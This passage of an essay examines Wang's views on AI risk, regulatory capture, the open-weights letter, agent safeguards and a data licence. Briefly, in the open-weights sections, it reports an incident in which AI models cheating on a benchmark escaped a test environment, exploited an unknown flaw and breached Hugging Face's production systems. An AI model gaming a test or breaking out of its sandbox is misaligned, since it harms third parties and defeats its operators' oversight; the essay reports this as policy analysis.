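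*Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), a declaration by the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, would bar automated systems from the final decision to launch and calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command. Wang's remark about fly-by-wire shows why a rule about the final decision is not enough. If software detects the attack, judges how serious it is and recommends a reply, a president with a few minutes to decide may be no more in control than a pilot who believes in the wire. The declaration partly addresses this by asking nuclear states to allow more time for decisions and to give up postures that rely on launching as soon as a warning arrives. A launch also can't be put right afterwards, so the kind of record that would protect a loan applicant is little help here.

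The declaration raises several of Wang's other concerns. It warns that AI capabilities are becoming concentrated in a small number of countries and companies, and that peace depends on a shared reality which information warfare can destroy. It also says that nobody should let AI improve itself fully automatically without the means to monitor and stop the process, and it calls for ways to coordinate a slowdown in frontier development. Self-improving AI is central to the extinction argument that Wang plays down, but the people who adopted the declaration saw no need to choose between that danger and the ones he puts first.

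## What he says about motives and what he would do instead

### Who gains from the hype

Wang thinks people compare AI to a bomb partly because it helps them raise money. In February 2025 he told High Signal that the politicians in Paris who spoke of a new Manhattan Project were promising a hundred billion for data centres or a European model. The transcript garbles a name here, but he probably meant Emmanuel Macron, who had just announced €109 billion of AI investment in France.

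Wang blamed capital markets and Silicon Valley for the fixation on models. He expects the big models to end up much alike and thinks a company's own data matters more. His most concrete example is the market for developers' tools. He said that makers of AI tools, unlike the researchers who built scientific Python, release a product to collect approval on the code-sharing site GitHub and then raise venture capital, which leaves developers with dozens of overlapping frameworks that may be gone in a year. He would rather investors waited until a few tools had won users without their help. Wang has watched this market from inside for years, but Anaconda also competes in it.

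Wang was equally tired of people who want $500 billion for chips and people who want to shut all the data centres and "nuke them from orbit". The $500 billion matches the figure for Stargate, a data-centre project announced at the White House a few weeks earlier. The call to nuke data centres caricatures a real proposal. In 2023 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike to enforce a worldwide halt. Wang suggests what the spenders gain from their story, but he doesn't suggest a motive for the people who want a shutdown.

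A month earlier, on The Jim Rutt Show, he had made nearly the opposite complaint, that many people stand to profit by selling a vision in which automated systems are not running ahead of us. These people play AI down, whereas the politicians in Paris talked it up. A company could do both by promising investors a revolution and customers a harmless assistant. Wang named nobody, so the accusation is hard to check.

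High Signal's host, not Wang, said that the attention to models involves some "kayfabe", a professional wrestling term for pretending that staged fights are real.

### A charge he has not made

Critics of AI regulation often accuse the leading companies of regulatory capture, which means bending rules or regulators to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. The investor Bill Gurley made an early version of this accusation, saying that AI companies were criticizing open source to officials because it was their biggest threat (Fortune, 2023). An op-ed in The Wall Street Journal, republished by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, called the suppression of open source the "true purpose" of AI regulation. According to Contrary Research, Vice President JD Vance said at the Paris summit that governments should ask who benefits from a safety rule when a "massive incumbent" requests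 it.

Wang attended that summit, and his complaints about it a week later concerned spending and imagery. He does not appear to have publicly accused AI companies of seeking regulation to shut out rivals. The closest example is an interview, Techstrong TV's *The Debate Over OpenAI* (May 2025), which concerns transparency and dependence on proprietary systems. Wang's distrust of hype and liking for open source are not reason enough to attribute Gurley's view to him, although he might well agree with it.

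Capture also takes forms other than the one Gurley describes. For a 2024 study, researchers interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how industry influences it. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies shape which problems officials think about. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, and ten mentioned influence over academics. The experts mostly feared that capture would produce weak rules, no rules, or rules that favour some goals over others. A company can capture policy by asking for regulation or by fighting it, and AI companies fought it while the European Union was writing its AI Act. Agenda-setting is close to Wang's complaint about who is driving the conversation.

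Suppose a leading laboratory asks for a law requiring every frontier model developer to pay for outside testing, then wait 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Critics would call this regulatory capture, but the charge is hard to settle even in a case this simple.

Such a law would restrict the laboratory that asked for it and leave most start-ups alone, so it would be a poor way to keep start-ups out. It could still protect the leaders. A challenger approaching the frontier would have to pay for the same tests out of a smaller income, and if everyone waits 90 days, whoever is ahead stays ahead. These are good reasons to examine whom the law would burden and to change its details, but they don't show whether the danger is real, since people can profit from warning about a real danger.

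The warnings come from other employees as well as executives. In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Most have no obvious way to profit from the letter. Those who own shares in their employers might lose money in a slowdown, or make some if it protected their employer's lead. Guessing at their motives, or at Wang's, is not very useful.

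### The open-weights letter

Wang's employer has a stake in this argument too. In the summer of 2026, supporters of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, feared that the US government would restrict such models. Interconnects' *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* cited an executive order on reviewing AI models and a government action that cut off foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's most advanced models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter dated 24 July 2026, compared open models with the open-source software that now supports most of the internet. More than 270 companies and organisations eventually signed it.

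Anaconda (2026) gave its reasons for signing on 30 July in *Why Anaconda Signed the Open Weights AI Letter*. The statement is the company's and does not mention Wang. A companion post, Anaconda's *Open Weights* (2026), is in the first person but does not identify Wang as the writer.

Anaconda argued that customers can inspect an open model but must take a closed one on trust, and that a closed market would leave three or four laboratories in charge. It conceded that openness alone does not make a model secure, because somebody still has to test and govern it, and recommended its own products for that work. The statement also opens with the question of how a model was trained, which can't be determined from open weights alone. A bank that downloads the parameters can run, test and freeze the model, but most developers of open-weight models don't release the training data. Wang had said much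 the same to High Signal, comparing the secrecy and legal mess around training data to the graphite fire at Chernobyl.

Anaconda plainly has a commercial interest in customers having many models to choose from. That month it announced in *Numerically Speaking* (2026) that it had bought Kilo Code, a programming tool with more than 3 million users that can send work to more than 500 models. Nvidia, another signatory, sells chips to people who run their own models, and Fortune (2026) asked whether the big companies' enthusiasm for keeping Chinese models available was genuine. Wang's case is a little more complicated, because he was defending open source long before this purchase and sits on the board of the Center for Humane Technology, which criticises his industry.

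The main objection to open weights is that nobody can take them back. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model can patch it, block a user or switch the model off. Once people have downloaded the weights, their copies keep working, and anyone with some skill can train the safeguards out. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted that Amodei has made this argument. The article also described an incident from that July in which OpenAI models trying to cheat on a benchmark broke out of a test environment, exploited an unknown software flaw and breached the production systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

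Nvidia replied that misuse is not unique to open systems, and that defenders need models they can inspect, adapt and run on their own machines, especially when an attack is moving fast. The letter, quoted in Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), adds that closed models can be breached or "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". The July incident supports that, since OpenAI's models were closed. But neither reply deals with recall. OpenAI could at least stop running the models that attacked Hugging Face, but if the weights had been public, it could have stopped only its own copies.

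How much this matters depends on what the model can do. Nobody needs to recall a model that builds simple websites, and Wang's own example, a lender using a model to read loan applications, doesn't require the most capable one. His remedy is therefore easier to defend than a blanket right to release anything. But he also predicted a further hundredfold gain in model performance. If he is right, models that run on a desktop will have abilities that now need a data centre, and the objection will apply to them too.

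### Small models, marked boundaries and public education

Wang's case for small, local models is mostly about control. He accepted on Rutt's programme that a company worried about secrecy could rent a private copy of GPT from Microsoft. But if the supplier keeps changing the model, the company can't guarantee that next month's answers will match this month's. He suggested that several small models, an arrangement he called "10 raccoons in a trench coat", could do most of what a large one does if they had time to check their work and tools such as a calculator and web search.

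However, running a model locally gives control to whoever owns the machine, who is often not the person who needs protection. A lender that runs its own model depends less on OpenAI but has just as much power over loan applicants. A toymaker could put a small open model inside a Furby and nudge a family without using a data centre.

Wang would treat AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, like industrial robot arms, which have a cage and a stop button. His conversation on High Signal suggests what the cage might consist of. If a manager asks for last year's sales by region, the person decides what to ask and which database tables are relevant, and the model writes the query. Before the query runs, a separate, ordinary program checks that it touches only those tables. Wang also wanted a display of every file that generated code tries to read or write, and suggested having models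 assemble known pieces of code instead of writing arbitrary new ones.

The check on tables would catch a query that accesses the payroll, but it would miss one that deletes the sales records, because those are in a permitted table. So the agent should also have read-only access. Bowne-Anderson made this point, comparing it to the access he would give an intern. Even then, a query can use the right table but add up the wrong column, and somebody who knows the business has to notice the mistake.

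These are sensible precautions, and engineers can adopt them without waiting for a law. They work best against mistakes. The models that breached Hugging Face were already inside a boundary and got through it by finding a flaw their operators didn't know about.

Wang's other remedy is education. He told High Signal that a country would do better to teach its people what AI is, what it isn't and how they might use it than to spend a hundred billion on a frontier model. He went further with Rutt, saying that raising awareness was the only real thing to do for now that was both honest and moral. He has not said what such a programme would teach or cost.

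Education helps most where people have a choice. A parent who knows what a talking toy records can decide not to buy it, and voters who understand the technology can demand better laws. Education helps less for a loan applicant, who can't choose the lender's software, or for an F-16 pilot, who can't fly the plane without its control program even after learning exactly how it works.

### Terms for an essay

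Of his remedies, Wang has worked hardest on the Anaconda ML Public License (AMPL), which responds to a gap in copyright. Copyright protects the expression of an idea, such as the words of an essay, but not the idea itself. The internet activist John Perry Barlow compared expression to a bottle and ideas to the wine. In Wang's version, a language model can fill its glass and leave the bottle full and unopened. He wanted authors to be able to say how AI developers may use their work, whether or not training on it infringes copyright.

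Rutt proposed testing the idea on a new essay posted online. Under Wang's sample terms, the author links the essay to a licence that lets anyone train on it if they offer the resulting model free to teachers and researchers. A university that does so owes nothing, and a company that sells its model pays only after it reaches some threshold. Anyone who uses the essay must also pass on certain freedoms to the model's users, much as some open-source licences require programmers to share what they build.

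The first difficulty is that a licence matters only to people who need permission. In June 2025 a federal judge in California, William Alsup, ruled that Anthropic's training on books it had bought was fair use, an exception to copyright, but that keeping pirated copies was not. If other courts agree, a company that obtains the essay lawfully could ignore the licence's terms unless it had accepted them in a contract. Wang pointed out that software companies rely on contracts for this reason. But their customers click to accept the terms, which a program collecting web pages doesn't do. Rutt thought only legislation could settle the matter.

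Enforcement would also be hard. The author would have to find out that a company had used the essay, and companies seldom publish their training data. The Open Source Initiative's *New licensing initiatives for AI training data* warns that tracking violations takes more resources than most individual creators have, and that it is legally uncertain how share-alike terms carry over from training data to a model's output. Wang noted that a developer could train in a permissive country and carry the model out on a flash drive.

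Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, and a 2,000-word essay is roughly 2,700 tokens. If a company set aside $1 billion for authors and divided it among them by length, the essay would earn about 18 cents. The terms might be worth more to a newspaper or a large group of authors bargaining together.

Rutt also worried that companies that had already trained on everything would keep their advantage, while newcomers would have to pay for new work. Wang answered that anyone using unlicensed data was taking a legal risk. That may be true, but large companies can afford to lose. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle the case before Alsup and continued operating.

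There is demand for something like this. Creative Commons, which writes the best-known licences for sharing creative work, has explored letting authors say "no, unless…" to AI. It recognised that offering this choice might shrink the stock of freely shared work, but found that without it people might stop sharing altogether.

Wang planned drafting workshops for early 2025 and hoped that the social network Bluesky would be the first to offer the licence. Bluesky users had recently forced someone to withdraw a dataset of a million of their posts. On 16 April, Wang and Chandler Vaughn spoke at Harvard about a legal framework for shared AI resources. The Berkman Klein Center's *New Legal Directions for a Global AI Commons* (2025) calls Vaughn his "company cofounder". Wang told High Signal that he and Travis Oliphant started Anaconda, so the phrase may refer to another company. The public record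 ends there, and Anaconda does not appear to have released a licence.

AI Commons' *AMPL* describes a draft licence with the same initials, the "AI Model Public License". It is at version 0.9 and under legal review, with optional modules for passing on terms and for payment above a revenue threshold. The resemblance is close, but AI Commons traces the project to its own work from 2018 and mentions neither Wang nor Anaconda. Neither Wang nor Vaughn is on its *People* page. Without evidence of a link, this appears to be a separate project. AI Commons also says that its text is a demonstration and that it isn't asking anyone to adopt it.

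### The "constitutional approach to intelligence"

Wang's broadest remedy is also his least developed. In its summary of the 2026 conversation, Plutopia calls it a "constitutional approach to intelligence" that would limit concentrations of technological power and support local and open AI. The hosts don't say who would write the constitution or what would happen to a company that broke it.

Anthropic also uses the word "constitution" for the document that sets out how it wants its Claude models to behave, which it writes and can revise itself. A political constitution restrains the people in charge, who usually can't rewrite it alone. Wang's concern about concentrated power suggests that he means something closer to the political kind. It might cap the computing power one company may control or give people a right to move their personal history to a competitor, but these are guesses.

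Either rule would need a government strong enough to enforce it against some of the world's richest companies. Open models make enforcement harder in one respect, because no regulator can supervise every copy of a file. The rules would have to apply to what people and companies do with AI, and Wang has not said which uses he would forbid.
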